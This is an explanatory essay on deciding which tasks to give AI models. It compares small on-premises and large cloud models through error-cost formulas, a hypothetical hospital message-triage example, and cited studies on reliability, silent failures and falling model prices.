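# Deciding which tasks an AI model can be trusted with, given its verified reliability

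## What has to be decided, and the terms used to decide it

An organisation that uses AI models has to decide which tasks to give them. Most of these models are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer messages, sort documents or write computer code. A small model is cheap to run, often on a phone, a laptop or a single server. The largest run in data centres, and customers use them over the internet and pay by usage. A larger model tends to make fewer mistakes, but it costs more to run, and the customer usually has to send its data to somebody else's machines.

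Whether a model deserves trust can't be decided until the task is specified. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define trust as the degree to which whoever delegates a task believes that the agent can carry it out as asked and as meant. They distinguish trust from reputation, which is an agent's public record. An agent with an excellent record may still not meet the demands of a particular high-stakes task.

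A model's performance can vary widely on what looks like the same task. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well several systems flagged patient messages that described a medical hazard. Claude Opus 4.7, a large model from Anthropic, flagged 81.5% of the hazards in a set of 41 physician-scripted cases. It flagged only 29.7% of the hazards in 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Although the scripted set held only 27 hazards, the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. The real messages used simpler language and far more slang.

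Verified reliability means how often a model does a given task correctly, as measured on cases like those it will meet, with the uncertainty stated. It is more useful here than a general measure of how good the model is. A score on scripted cases does not establish verified reliability on real ones.

An organisation has to decide which model to use, where to run it, and how to check its output. The model can run on-device (on the user's own phone or computer, so that inputs need not leave it), on-premises (on servers the organisation controls), or in a provider's cloud. A person can read every result or only some of them, an automatic test can check them, or they can go unchecked. These choices affect one another. A rule that data may not leave the building excludes most of the largest models, and a thorough check can make a fairly weak model acceptable.

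### A hospital inbox

In an invented example, a hospital group receives 10,000 patient messages a week, of which 100 are urgent. A model reads each message and flags the ones it classes as urgent. Flagged messages go straight to a nurse, and the others wait in the ordinary queue. This is a monitoring task, in which the model checks a stream of cases and must flag the few that need attention.

The hospital has two candidates, a small model on its own machines and a larger model in a provider's cloud. The last row of the table shows a "model" that never flags anything.

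| | Hits (urgent, flagged) | Misses (urgent, not flagged) | False alarms (not urgent, flagged) | Correct non-flags (not urgent, not flagged) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, on-premises | 92 | 8 | 495 | 9,405 | 95.0% |
| Cloud model | 97 | 3 | 297 | 9,603 | 97.0% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99.0% |

A miss, or false negative, is a case that the model should have flagged but did not. The base rate is the share of all cases that need a flag, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a flag that the model flags, which is 92% for the small model and 97% for the cloud model.

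Accuracy, in the last column, is the share of all messages that the model sorts correctly. The useless model scores highest, at 99%, even though it misses all 100 urgent messages. Because the base rate is low, a model that flags nothing still gets 9,900 messages right, and each urgent message it misses lowers its accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The two real models lose much more accuracy through false alarms than they gain by catching urgent messages.

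This happens with real systems too. Of the 2,000 Medicaid messages, 165 contained a hazard, a base rate of about 8%. (The rate in a whole inbox would be lower, because Basu and colleagues had first removed purely administrative messages.) Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3 of the 165 hazards but still classified 91.4% of messages correctly; flagging nothing would have scored 91.75%. A much simpler statistical classifier, which the researchers had fitted to earlier messages from the same service, caught 160 hazards but also flagged 1,665 harmless messages, so its accuracy was 16.5%. Neither system could sort the inbox alone, but ranking them by accuracy would favor Gemini, which missed almost every hazard.

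Sensitivity is also not enough on its own, because a model that flags every message scores 100%, so it should be reported with a measure of false alarms. The small model flags 587 messages a week, about one in six of them urgent, and the cloud model flags 394, about one in four of them urgent.

Suppose the hospital had estimated the two sensitivities from a single week's trial of 10,000 messages. Only the 100 urgent messages would count toward sensitivity. With that sample, a standard 95% interval would run from about 85% to 96% for the small model and from about 92% to 99% for the cloud model. The ranges overlap, so one such week would leave some doubt about how large the gap is.

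### What a case costs

To compare arrangements that differ in running cost, in checking and in errors, it helps to put everything in one currency. The basic rule is that the expected cost of a case equals the running cost, plus the checking cost, plus the chance of an error that nobody catches times what that error costs. In symbols:

*E = r + k + p(1 − c)λ*

The cost of running the model on one case is *r*, and the cost of checking one case is *k*. The chance that the model gets the case wrong is *p*, and the chance that the check catches a wrong result in time to correct it is *c*, so the chance that an error gets through is *p*(1 − *c*). The price of error, λ, is the most the organisation would pay to avoid one wrong result on this task.

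The price of error comes from Zellinger and Thomson (2025), who treat it in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* as the sum that would just compensate an organisation for suffering the error. It varies greatly by task. They suggest that it likely exceeds $100 for a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, and that it may be about $1 for a search box in an online shop. For diagnosis, they derive a figure from malpractice data. Their formula includes the costs of running the model, delay, errors and cases the model declines to answer. It has no separate term for checking, so the price of error has to account for any chance that somebody catches the mistake. The rule above separates that chance from the price, which matters when the same kind of error is easy to catch in one setting and hard to catch in another.

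A monitoring task needs separate penalties for misses and false alarms, because they do different damage. The system already in use on the Medicaid messages included a controller whose designers had set the penalty for a missed hazard at 25 times the penalty for a false alarm. The version of the controller that followed those penalties most directly flagged 1,828 of the 2,000 messages and caught 154 of the 165 hazards. Setting the penalties therefore also sets, in effect, how many messages the nurses have to review.

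Now the hospital. When the model raises a false alarm, the nurse reads the message and sees that it is not urgent, so the error costs one reading and goes no further. It belongs under checking. A miss gets no such reading, so for misses *c* is close to zero. If reading one flagged message costs *n* in a nurse's time and λ is the price of a miss, the expected cost per message is:

- small model: *r*(small) + 0.0587*n* + 0.0008λ
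- cloud model: *r*(cloud) + 0.0394*n* + 0.0003λ

The cloud model is ahead on both checking and errors. The small model's only possible advantages are that it costs less to run and that the messages never leave the hospital's machines. The formula already includes the running cost, but privacy is harder to account for. Zellinger and Thomson allow for it as another factor with a price, which works if the hospital regards exposure of its data as a loss it could in principle accept. If the law or a contract forbids sending the messages out, the hospital cannot use the cloud model.

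### Errors that show and errors that do not

Most of the difficulty is in *c*, which depends more on the task than on the model. For example, a programmer might ask a model for code and then run tests on it. If the code is wrong in a way the tests cover, a test fails and the programmer knows within seconds. The check takes very little effort and catches many errors. Tomašev and colleagues count code among the tasks a machine can verify, provided that suitable test cases exist.

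*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of feedback can help. The study covered 2,518 runs by agents, which are models that carry out a long task step by step on their own. The agents that repaired software overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or a crash report exposed the error. Agents that operated a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to poorer feedback in the terminal setting. The two sets of tasks surely differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, but the software result shows that a model that mostly misses its own errors can still finish the job if something else exposes them.

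But coding is a task with visible errors only to the extent that somebody has written the right tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 agent runs on two collections of security-focused programming tasks and reports 170 confirmed silent failures. Many of these were presumably in code that a hurried reviewer would have accepted.

An unflagged urgent message is much worse. It is a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal and raises no alarm. With the small model, eight urgent messages a week sit in the ordinary queue among 9,405 that belong there, and are handled the same way. The hospital may find out when a patient telephones again or arrives in the emergency department, after the delay has done harm. A nurse who read all 10,000 messages promptly would catch the misses, but then the model would have saved no reading. Otherwise, staff have to look for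 misses by auditing a sample of unflagged messages or by planting seeded cases, whose right answers are known in advance. The nurses see all 495 false alarms, so their everyday impression of the model is based on the errors that matter less.

The person or program that receives a wrong result may not notice that anything is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents worked through multi-step tasks with software tools that Kraishan had rigged to fail once. When the tool returned an explicit error message, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault. Instructing the agents to check each result made no difference. The study tested whether agents notice their tools'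 faults, not whether people notice a model's, but it is relevant to any plan to have one model check another.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in about 63,000 of them, and in 79% of those the failure was invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Most of the conversations consisted of a single request, which left the user no later turn in which to complain, and among longer conversations the share was 50%. Some users who said nothing may also have noticed the failure and left. When Potts and Sudhof gave four newer models 2,000 of the requests, failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible. An organisation that waits for complaints will undercount errors by a wide margin, and better models do not obviously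 change that.

### Four views on how to decide

Suppose an organisation accepts all of this. It can still reason in at least four ways.

One view is that whoever assigns the task should decide what reliability it needs, test the candidates, and choose the smallest model that meets the requirement. The hospital's small model would get the inbox if the required sensitivity were 90%, but not if it were 95%. Zellinger and Thomson argue instead for the strongest model available, because for any substantial task the cost of errors is likely to far exceed the cost of running the model. A third approach starts with where the data may stay and considers only the models that can run there. The last view, for which Tomašev and colleagues supply much of the reasoning, considers the consequences of an error and how easily the result can be checked before it considers models. It holds that no model should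 work unchecked, whatever its score, where a wrong result would be hard to detect and would do grave or irreversible harm.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Choosing the smallest model that passes is sensible only if passing predicts reliability in use, and the drop from 81.5% to 29.7% on patient messages is a reason to doubt that it always does. The hospital could try to avoid the choice by letting the small model handle most messages and sending the doubtful ones to the cloud, but it would then need a way to recognise which messages are doubtful. Keeping the data in-house leads to five extra misses a week in the invented hospital, and the effect in real organisations has to be measured. Applying any of these views requires a count of errors, including unnoticed errors in a monitoring task, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can obtain that count and what it would cost.

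## The view that the smallest model that passes should get the task

People who favour small models usually start from how agents work. An agent that handles a complaint calls a language model many times, and most of the calls are narrow, such as picking a tool, filling in a form or summarising a conversation in one line. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that using a large general model for every call is wasteful. They count a model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The paper contains no new benchmark, and Belcak calls it a position piece in a talk transcribed in Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language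 Models are the Future*.

### The case for small models in agents

Belcak and colleagues claim that small models are capable enough for these calls, cost less and suit them better.

The evidence on capability consists of benchmark results, mostly from the companies that built the small models. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common sense and coding while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Those rivals are now old, but cheap models have improved too. In OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6*, the low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna scores 84.04% on BrowseComp, a test of searching for obscure facts, at a cost of $1.33. Three months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.36% for $33.27. OpenAI reported these figures about its own models. Luna also runs on OpenAI's servers, so its results are better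 evidence about cheap models than about models that fit on a laptop.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model of 7 billion parameters responds faster and uses less energy and computation than one of 70 to 175 billion, by a factor of 10 to 30. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of one task, takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so a team can correct a behaviour overnight. The price gap between large and small models may now be wider than this at the top of the market. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, puts Anthropic's large Opus 5 at 100 times the cost of models like Luna.

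According to the argument about suitability, developers write long prompts to confine a general model to a small part of what it can do. If an agent uses only that part, a small model fine-tuned on the same prompts should be enough. Ordinary program code usually reads the output and fails if the format is wrong, so a model that has learned only one format is useful. An agent can also call a different model at each step, so a developer can keep a large model for planning and use small ones for routine work. Each call also produces a prompt and an answer that developers can later use as training data.

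Belcak and colleagues estimate the share of calls that small models could reliably take over in three open-source agents: about 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on the kinds of call each agent makes, and they describe no measurement and don't report replacing any calls. They would leave work such as software architecture, debugging and recovery from unexpected errors to large models, so small models could handle 70% of the calls and still make a much smaller share of the decisions that determine whether a job succeeds.

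### Objections and replies

Belcak and colleagues write that the most common objection to their view is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, however narrow the task. Studies of scaling, which track how performance grows with size, support this objection. So does the hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub", a mechanism for combining meaning across languages and kinds of data, which small models lack room for. Belcak and colleagues answer that scaling studies hold a model's design fixed, whereas small models do better with designs of their own. A developer can also fine-tune a small model, or afford to let it reason for longer. They also think agents break problems into pieces so simple that the broad understanding a hub provides adds little.

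These replies support the claim that a small model can often reach a given standard, which is enough for this view. They don't establish that the small model would be better than the large one, since an organisation could fine-tune the large one too. How much it helps to break a problem into steps depends on the task. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports 85–97% accuracy on a set of genomics tasks from models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, inside an agent that splits each question into steps. But deciding whether a patient's message is urgent is already a single short call, so there is little to split.

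Another objection is economies of scale. A cloud provider can keep a general model busy with many customers' requests, while a specialist model may sit idle and still need someone to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this is valid and that the answer varies by case, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. The hospital's 10,000 messages a week come to about one a minute, so a server dedicated to them would probably be idle most of the time.

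They also concede that the head start of large models could be decisive. Companies have already invested heavily in central infrastructure ($57 billion, by an estimate the paper cites), developers judge small models on general benchmarks, and small models get less publicity.

In a letter that NVIDIA published in July 2025, Alexei Novikov raised a possibility the paper had left out, that one large reasoning model could replace all the separate calls, as some practitioners believe. That would leave few narrow calls to give to small models. Belcak agreed that people make this argument, but replied that small models can also reason within specialised tasks.

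### Moving calls from a large model to small ones

For developers who accept the case, Belcak and colleagues set out a procedure:

1. Record every model call that is not part of the conversation with the user, including the prompt, the response and any use of tools. Encrypt the logs and anonymise them.
2. Gather 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and remove personal, medical and other sensitive details.
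3. Use software to group similar calls, so that recurring tasks emerge, such as summarising one type of document.
4. Pick candidate small models for each task, considering their abilities, benchmark results, licences and hardware needs.
5. Fine-tune the candidates on the examples for their task. In some cases, train them to imitate the large model's outputs, which is called distillation.
6. Retrain the small models from time to time on new data, along with the router that picks a model for each request.

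The list has no explicit step for comparing the small model with the large one on fresh cases and deciding whether to switch. Sharma and Mehta (2025) partly supply this step in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a survey that recommends small models by default and large ones as a fallback. They propose starting with a shadow run, in which the new model processes live cases but nobody acts on its results. After the switch, they would restore the old model automatically if, for example, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell by more than two percentage points.

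The second step would be harder for the hospital than it looks. One week's inbox contains 10,000 examples, the suggested minimum, but only 100 of them are urgent.

### Setting a pass mark and shrinking the model

Google's guide for web developers, *Choose a small, efficient model* (web.dev, 2025), recommends that they "prototype big, deploy small". The developer first tries the largest model to find out whether the task is possible at all, and collects a set of inputs with ideal outputs. They then test models from the smallest upwards and choose the first that gives acceptable results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* instead recommends starting with the most capable model and moving to smaller ones for as long as the results remain acceptable. If smaller models always performed worse, both searches would end at the same model. But a smaller model sometimes performs better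 than a larger one, especially after fine-tuning, so a developer who works downwards and stops at the first failure may overlook a smaller model that would have passed.

The pass mark can be based on the cost of errors. In an example from OpenAI's *Model selection*, a model sorts news articles into real and fake. Each correct decision saves $50 of human review, and each wrong one costs $300. A model with accuracy *a* breaks even when 50*a* = 300(1 − *a*), so *a* is 300/350, or about 86%. OpenAI suggests aiming for 90%. In its trial, which used models that are now old, GPT-4o reached 91.5% with five examples in the prompt, at a cost of $11.92 for 1,000 articles. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled articles, reached the same accuracy for $0.21.

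This calculation treats missing a fake story and rejecting a true one as equally bad. The hospital would need a separate mark for each kind of error, since flagging nothing already scores 99% accuracy. Suppose it requires at least 90% sensitivity and at most 600 flagged messages a week. The small model would pass, with 92% and 587. The cloud model catches five more urgent messages a week, but under the rule, that difference doesn't count once the small model has passed. Anyone who thinks those five messages matter has to raise the sensitivity mark, so setting the marks is a large part of the decision.

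### Two companies that switched

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, applied the method to one part of Fin, its automated support agent. This part reads a conversation and restates the customer's problem in a form Fin can search with, or returns nothing if the customer has only written something like "thanks" or "hmmm". GPT-4.1 had been both detecting and restating problems, using a prompt with more than 80 examples. Intercom's engineers moved the detection to ModernBERT, which classifies text but does not write it. For the restatement, they fine-tuned several open models on 60,000 samples. The 8-billion-parameter versions fell short, but Qwen3 14B, which is slightly too big to count as small by NVIDIA's rule of thumb, matched GPT-4.1.

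Intercom then compared the old and new models on live traffic. With the new classifier, Fin's answer rate fell by 0.5 percentage points and the cost per transaction fell by 5%. With the new restating model, the answer rate fell by 0.1 percentage points and the cost by 12.5%. Customer satisfaction did not change in either case. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Open Models*, Chain of Thought's interview with the company's chief AI officer, reports that a single summarising task, apparently the restating one, had cost $250,000 a month, and that the company saved nearly all of it. Intercom's reported live measures do not include a count of misread problems.

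The other case comes from NVIDIA itself, so it is not independent support for Belcak's position. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) describe an internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees. One component sends each question to one of seven specialist sources, such as IT help or the holiday calendar. They replaced that component's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy stayed at 96%, and the delay fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds.

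| | Large model | Small model, fine-tuned | Same small model, untuned | Next smaller size tested, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (answer rate, offline) | 63.3% | 63.4% (14B) | 18.0% | 55.0% (8B) |
| Shukla and colleagues (routing accuracy) | 96% | 96% (8B) | 14% | 94% (3B) |

In both companies the small model was useless until engineers fine-tuned it. An organisation that lacks suitable training examples, or people who can fine-tune one, should not expect the same result from a small model off the shelf.

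NVIDIA's test was also rather easy to pass. The full collection of questions started with 729 original samples and 32 corrected errors. The assistant had also received 729 thumbs-up ratings, so the test probably favoured questions that the large model already handled well. The test used about 274 questions, 40% of the 685 in the collection, so the two-point gap between the 8-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions is only five or six questions.

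### What a pass mark can miss

The view depends on the pass mark measuring what matters, and Intercom's trials show how easily it might not. One version of Qwen3 14B scored 0.930 for how closely its restatements matched the reference in meaning, almost level with the winner's 0.938. But Intercom also measured its answer rate, which was only 36.4% because the model wrote nothing when a conversation was ambiguous.

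A small model can also be more accurate overall than a larger one while making more of the more harmful kind of error. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 11,621 recorded decisions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano about which caregivers a home-care agency should contact for a shift. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision. After weighting to match the full test set, the small model was right in 88.8% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in 86.6%, so the small model would pass a test that required only equal accuracy. But it approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for GPT-5.4-nano. The two had looked nearly the same on this measure when Wang used the older model's decisions as the answer key. The scheduler's labels come from one person and the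 sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The small model had not yet gone into service.

Sharma and Mehta recommend a measure with a similar weakness. They divide total cost by the number of successful tasks, and count a task as successful if the output has the right format and the tool call runs without error. A model that answered "not urgent" to every patient in perfect format would score very well on this measure. They acknowledge that relying heavily on such checks can hide reasoning errors.

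The view also assumes that hard cases are rare, or that the system can recognise them and pass them on. Fine-tuning works best where examples are plentiful. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a student model trained to imitate a teacher model beat it on average, but its whole lead came from diseases common in the training data. On the rarest group, with a median of seven training cases, the teacher was 1.6 percentage points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test set with more rare diseases would have shrunk or reversed the student's advantage. Wang's test covered only the 880 of 1,604 cases whose prompts were short enough for the small model's set-up, and the longer cases it left out may well have been harder.

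*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from medical imaging, where high overall accuracy can hide a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer. The hospital could face the same problem. If eight of its 100 urgent messages describe one unusual kind of emergency, and the small model misses only those eight, its sensitivity is still 92% and it passes. Scoring each kind of emergency separately would expose the problem, but with eight cases a week, measuring the model's sensitivity to any one kind well would take months.

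Even Sharma and Mehta would keep large models for some work, including safety-critical judgement when incoming cases differ markedly from the training data. A patient inbox nearly fits that description if patients describe symptoms in slang that was missing from the training examples, however well the small model scored on its test.

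## The view that the strongest available model should get the task

Zellinger and Thomson would give weight to the cloud model's five extra catches a week even after the small model had passed, by pricing each miss at whatever the hospital would pay to avoid it. They argue that a price on mistakes can settle the choice between a cheap model that makes more of them and an expensive one that makes fewer, which the usual chart of accuracy against cost can't do. On this basis, they recommend the most powerful model for most of the work that people now do.

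### Prices for errors, waiting and refusals

In their framework, each answer from a model earns a reward, which is negative because it adds up everything the answer cost:

reward = −(*C* + λ(latency) × *L* + λ(error) × *W* + λ(abstention) × *A*)

*C* is the running cost, and *L* is the latency, or how long the answer takes. *W* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *A* is 1 if the model declines to answer. The λs are the prices of an error, of each second of waiting, and of getting no answer. For a hospital that uses a model to take notes, Zellinger and Thomson suggest a latency price of perhaps $1 a minute, which matches a wage of $60 an hour. An online shop would set it much higher, since slow pages drive customers away.

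Over many cases *W* averages out to the error rate, and the best model is the one with the highest average reward. If two models always answer, it follows that the stronger one is worth having when

price of error > (extra running cost + price of latency × extra time) ÷ (difference in error rates)

Suppose the stronger model costs $0.05 more per question and gets 25 more questions right in every 100. If delay doesn't matter, the stronger model saves money when an error costs more than $0.20 ($0.05 ÷ 0.25).

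Zellinger and Thomson also prove that, under certain conditions, putting prices on errors and delay leads to the same choice as minimising running cost within set limits on both. A pass mark therefore implies a price for errors, even if nobody has calculated it.

### Six models on hard mathematics

To find where real models break even, they gave six models 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The other three were GPT-4.1 and two of Meta's Llama models. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long. The comparison used 2025 models and June 2025 prices, so the dollar figures apply only to that period.

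For reasoning models when waiting costs nothing, the paper gives a break-even price of $0.01 per error in its abstract and conclusion, but $0.20 in the results section and its chart. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, but both are very low. If a mistake means that a worker must redo a five-minute task, it costs more than $0.20 if the worker earns more than $2.40 an hour.

Waiting time affects the choice of model much more than running costs do. When waiting was priced at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the results section puts that threshold at $100, though the introduction gives $10. Even the reasoning models cost only about $0.01 to $0.10 a question to run, so if somebody is paid to wait for the answer, their time soon costs more than the model.

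The experiment supports "use the strongest model" less than it first appears to. The $0.20 figure compares the average of the three reasoning models with the average of the other three, whereas an organisation would pick the best of each. When Zellinger and Thomson compared individual models, Qwen3 was among the three that won in most situations, and it had the lowest price per token (the unit of text, often part of a word, by which providers bill). Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. The "strongest" model therefore has to mean the one that makes the fewest costly errors on the task in question, not the largest or most expensive one, and somebody has to measure those errors.

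These results on mathematics also may not hold for other work. Zellinger and Thomson took their questions from the MATH training set, so the models may have seen some of them. They also treated all wrong answers as equally bad, which is rarely true in a monitoring task.

### What a diagnostic error costs

The whole argument depends on the price of error, and Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate one for medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They multiply the average cost of a lawsuit by the chance that an error leads to one. To get that chance they use Bayes' theorem, a rule for turning a conditional probability around:

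price of error = cost of a lawsuit × P(error, given a lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) ÷ P(error)

- The mean malpractice payout is $485,348, which they round up to $500,000.
- Two thirds of lawsuits stem from a genuine error.
- A doctor has a 7.4% risk of a claim each year, or about one claim in 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is roughly one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. Allowing for several visits and several diagnoses per visit, they assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

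With these inputs, one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and the price of error is $333. The calculation supports only that figure, but the text introduces the estimate as "about $1,000" and later gives a range of $100 to $1,000.

Even $1,000 could be far too low as a measure of harm. The other 1,499 errors in every 1,500 add nothing to the estimate, however ill the patients became. The estimate also omits legal defence, further treatment and lost trust. It may overstate payouts, because it assumes the mean payout for every lawsuit, and some claims presumably fail. Worse, an undiscovered error can't lead to a lawsuit, so a hospital that priced errors this way would pay least to avoid those that stay hidden. If diagnostic errors were twice as common as assumed, the price of each would drop to $167, because the same number of lawsuits would be spread over more errors.

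### The hospital's break-even

Suppose the small model costs $0.001 a message to run, the cloud model costs $0.05, and each false alarm takes $2 of a nurse's time. The weekly costs are then:

- small model: $10 to run + $990 for 495 false alarms = $1,000, plus 8 times the price of a miss
- cloud model: $500 to run + $594 for 297 false alarms = $1,094, plus 3 times the price of a miss

The cloud model costs $94 more and avoids five misses, so it is the better choice if a miss costs more than $18.80. (Counting the time nurses spend reading true alarms would raise that figure to $20.80.) The cloud model costs 50 times as much to run, but its weekly bill before misses is only 9% higher because it wastes less of the nurses' time. Anyone who chose the small model because it passed a 90% sensitivity mark was implicitly assuming that a missed urgent message costs less than $18.80.

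The hospital could also have nurses read every message instead of using a model. If they missed nothing and reading each of the 9,900 non-urgent messages cost $2, the hospital would spend $19,800 a week on them.

| Price of a miss | Small model | Cloud model | Nurses read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,080 | $1,124 | $19,800 |
| $100 | $1,800 | $1,394 | $19,800 |
| $333 | $3,664 | $2,093 | $19,800 |
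| $1,000 | $9,000 | $4,094 | $19,800 |
| $10,000 | $81,000 | $31,094 | $19,800 |

The cloud model is the cheapest choice when a miss costs between about $19 and $6,200, and the nurses are the cheapest above that. Zellinger and Thomson's recommendation compares models with one another, so a high cost of error supports it only up to the point where a person becomes the better option.

### When nobody knows the price

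An organisation rarely knows its price of error exactly, and often doesn't need to. Zellinger and Thomson advise working out the best model for a range of prices, because the same model is often best across a wide range. In this example, a hospital that is sure a miss costs between $50 and $5,000 can choose the cloud model without further research. The break-even price also depends on the measured gap between the models. If the cloud model actually avoided only one miss a week instead of five, the break-even would be $94.

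The average cost of a miss is harder to estimate if most misses do little harm and a few are catastrophic, because rare disasters can dominate the average that the formula uses. Suppose that one miss in 1,000 leads to a death, which the hospital values at $10 million. A miss then costs at least $10,000 on average, so the nurses should read everything. With the lawsuit-based estimate of $333, the hospital would have chosen the cloud model. The hospital would need data on thousands of misses to estimate the one-in-1,000 rate, but it discovers very few of its misses.

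If the hospital won't put a finite price on a death, the formula still ranks the cloud model above the small one because it misses less. But both models then have an infinite expected cost, so the ranking no longer helps anyone decide whether to use either.

### High volumes, rare cases and people who wait

The break-even rises as important cases become rarer, which favours the cheap model. High volume alone does not change it, because ten times as many messages means ten times the running costs, false alarms and misses. Suppose only one message in a stream of 10,000 a week is urgent, and both models keep the same sensitivities and false-alarm rates. The cloud model still costs about $90 a week more, but it now avoids only one miss every 20 weeks, so the break-even rises to about $1,800. Many high-volume tasks, such as scanning records for a rare fault, are probably like this.

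Latency matters only if someone is waiting, and nobody waits while the hospital's software sorts the inbox, so a few seconds' delay costs almost nothing. If a receptionist whose time cost $1 a minute had to wait for each result, and the cloud model took three seconds longer, the delay would add $500 a week and raise the break-even to about $119. Zellinger and Thomson leave popular web services and passes through large databases to future work, because latency prices there are higher than any they tested. They found that a single large model usually beats a cascade once an error costs more than $0.10, though this depends on how well the small model judges its own answers.

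### Errors that are harder to spot

A stronger model's mistakes may also look more convincing. The share of cases that go out wrong, *p*(1 − *c*), depends on the catch rate *c* as well as the error rate *p*. Suppose a weak model gets 8% of cases wrong and reviewers catch three quarters of its errors, while a strong model gets 3% wrong and reviewers catch only a third. Either way, 2% of cases go out wrong, and the strong model costs the organisation more. Whether real models differ this much is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof found that newer models fail less often, but still mostly invisibly, which is at least a reason to measure *c* separately for each model.

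This objection has little force in the hospital inbox, because nobody checks the messages that either model leaves unflagged. The difficulty there is that the better model's misses are harder to count. An auditor would find about one miss in every 1,200 unflagged messages with the small model and about one in every 3,200 with the cloud model, so measuring the cloud model's misses takes nearly three times as much reading.

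### How changing prices move the break-even

In 2026, models are still cheap to run compared with wages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks long enough that the models succeed only half the time. But agents use far more text than a single mathematics question does. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which tests agents that work with data, a task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with a GLM model, at list prices of 6 October 2026. If Astra got 20 more tasks right in every 100, it would be worth the extra cost only when an error cost more than $42.

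Estimates of how fast prices are falling disagree, mainly because they measure different things. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) relates list prices to a capability score built from benchmark results. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. In the central estimate, this price fell only in 2025, though the data can't exclude a modest move either way between January and July 2026. The data also don't establish that the price of a completed task fell.

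Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu explains that Epoch's underlying estimate covers the years since 2023 and tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and limits on how much text a model may use. An organisation that switches to the cheapest option could therefore save more than Zhu's index suggests. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so Zhu can't use them to test Epoch's figure.

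If the hospital holds capability fixed, the cloud model's price has to fall only 19%, to just under about $0.041 a message, for its weekly bill to be lower than the small model's even if misses cost nothing. That would take about five months if prices fell 40% a year, and about one month at Epoch's rate. With prices flat, as they were in early 2026, the break-even point would not have moved.

The hospital would have to change models to get most of this saving. Zhu finds that the list price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year, because the gains came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A cheaper replacement is also not equal in every respect. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which costs five times as much per token. Luna does better on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on 14, and on a test of recall from long texts it scores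 41.3%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5.

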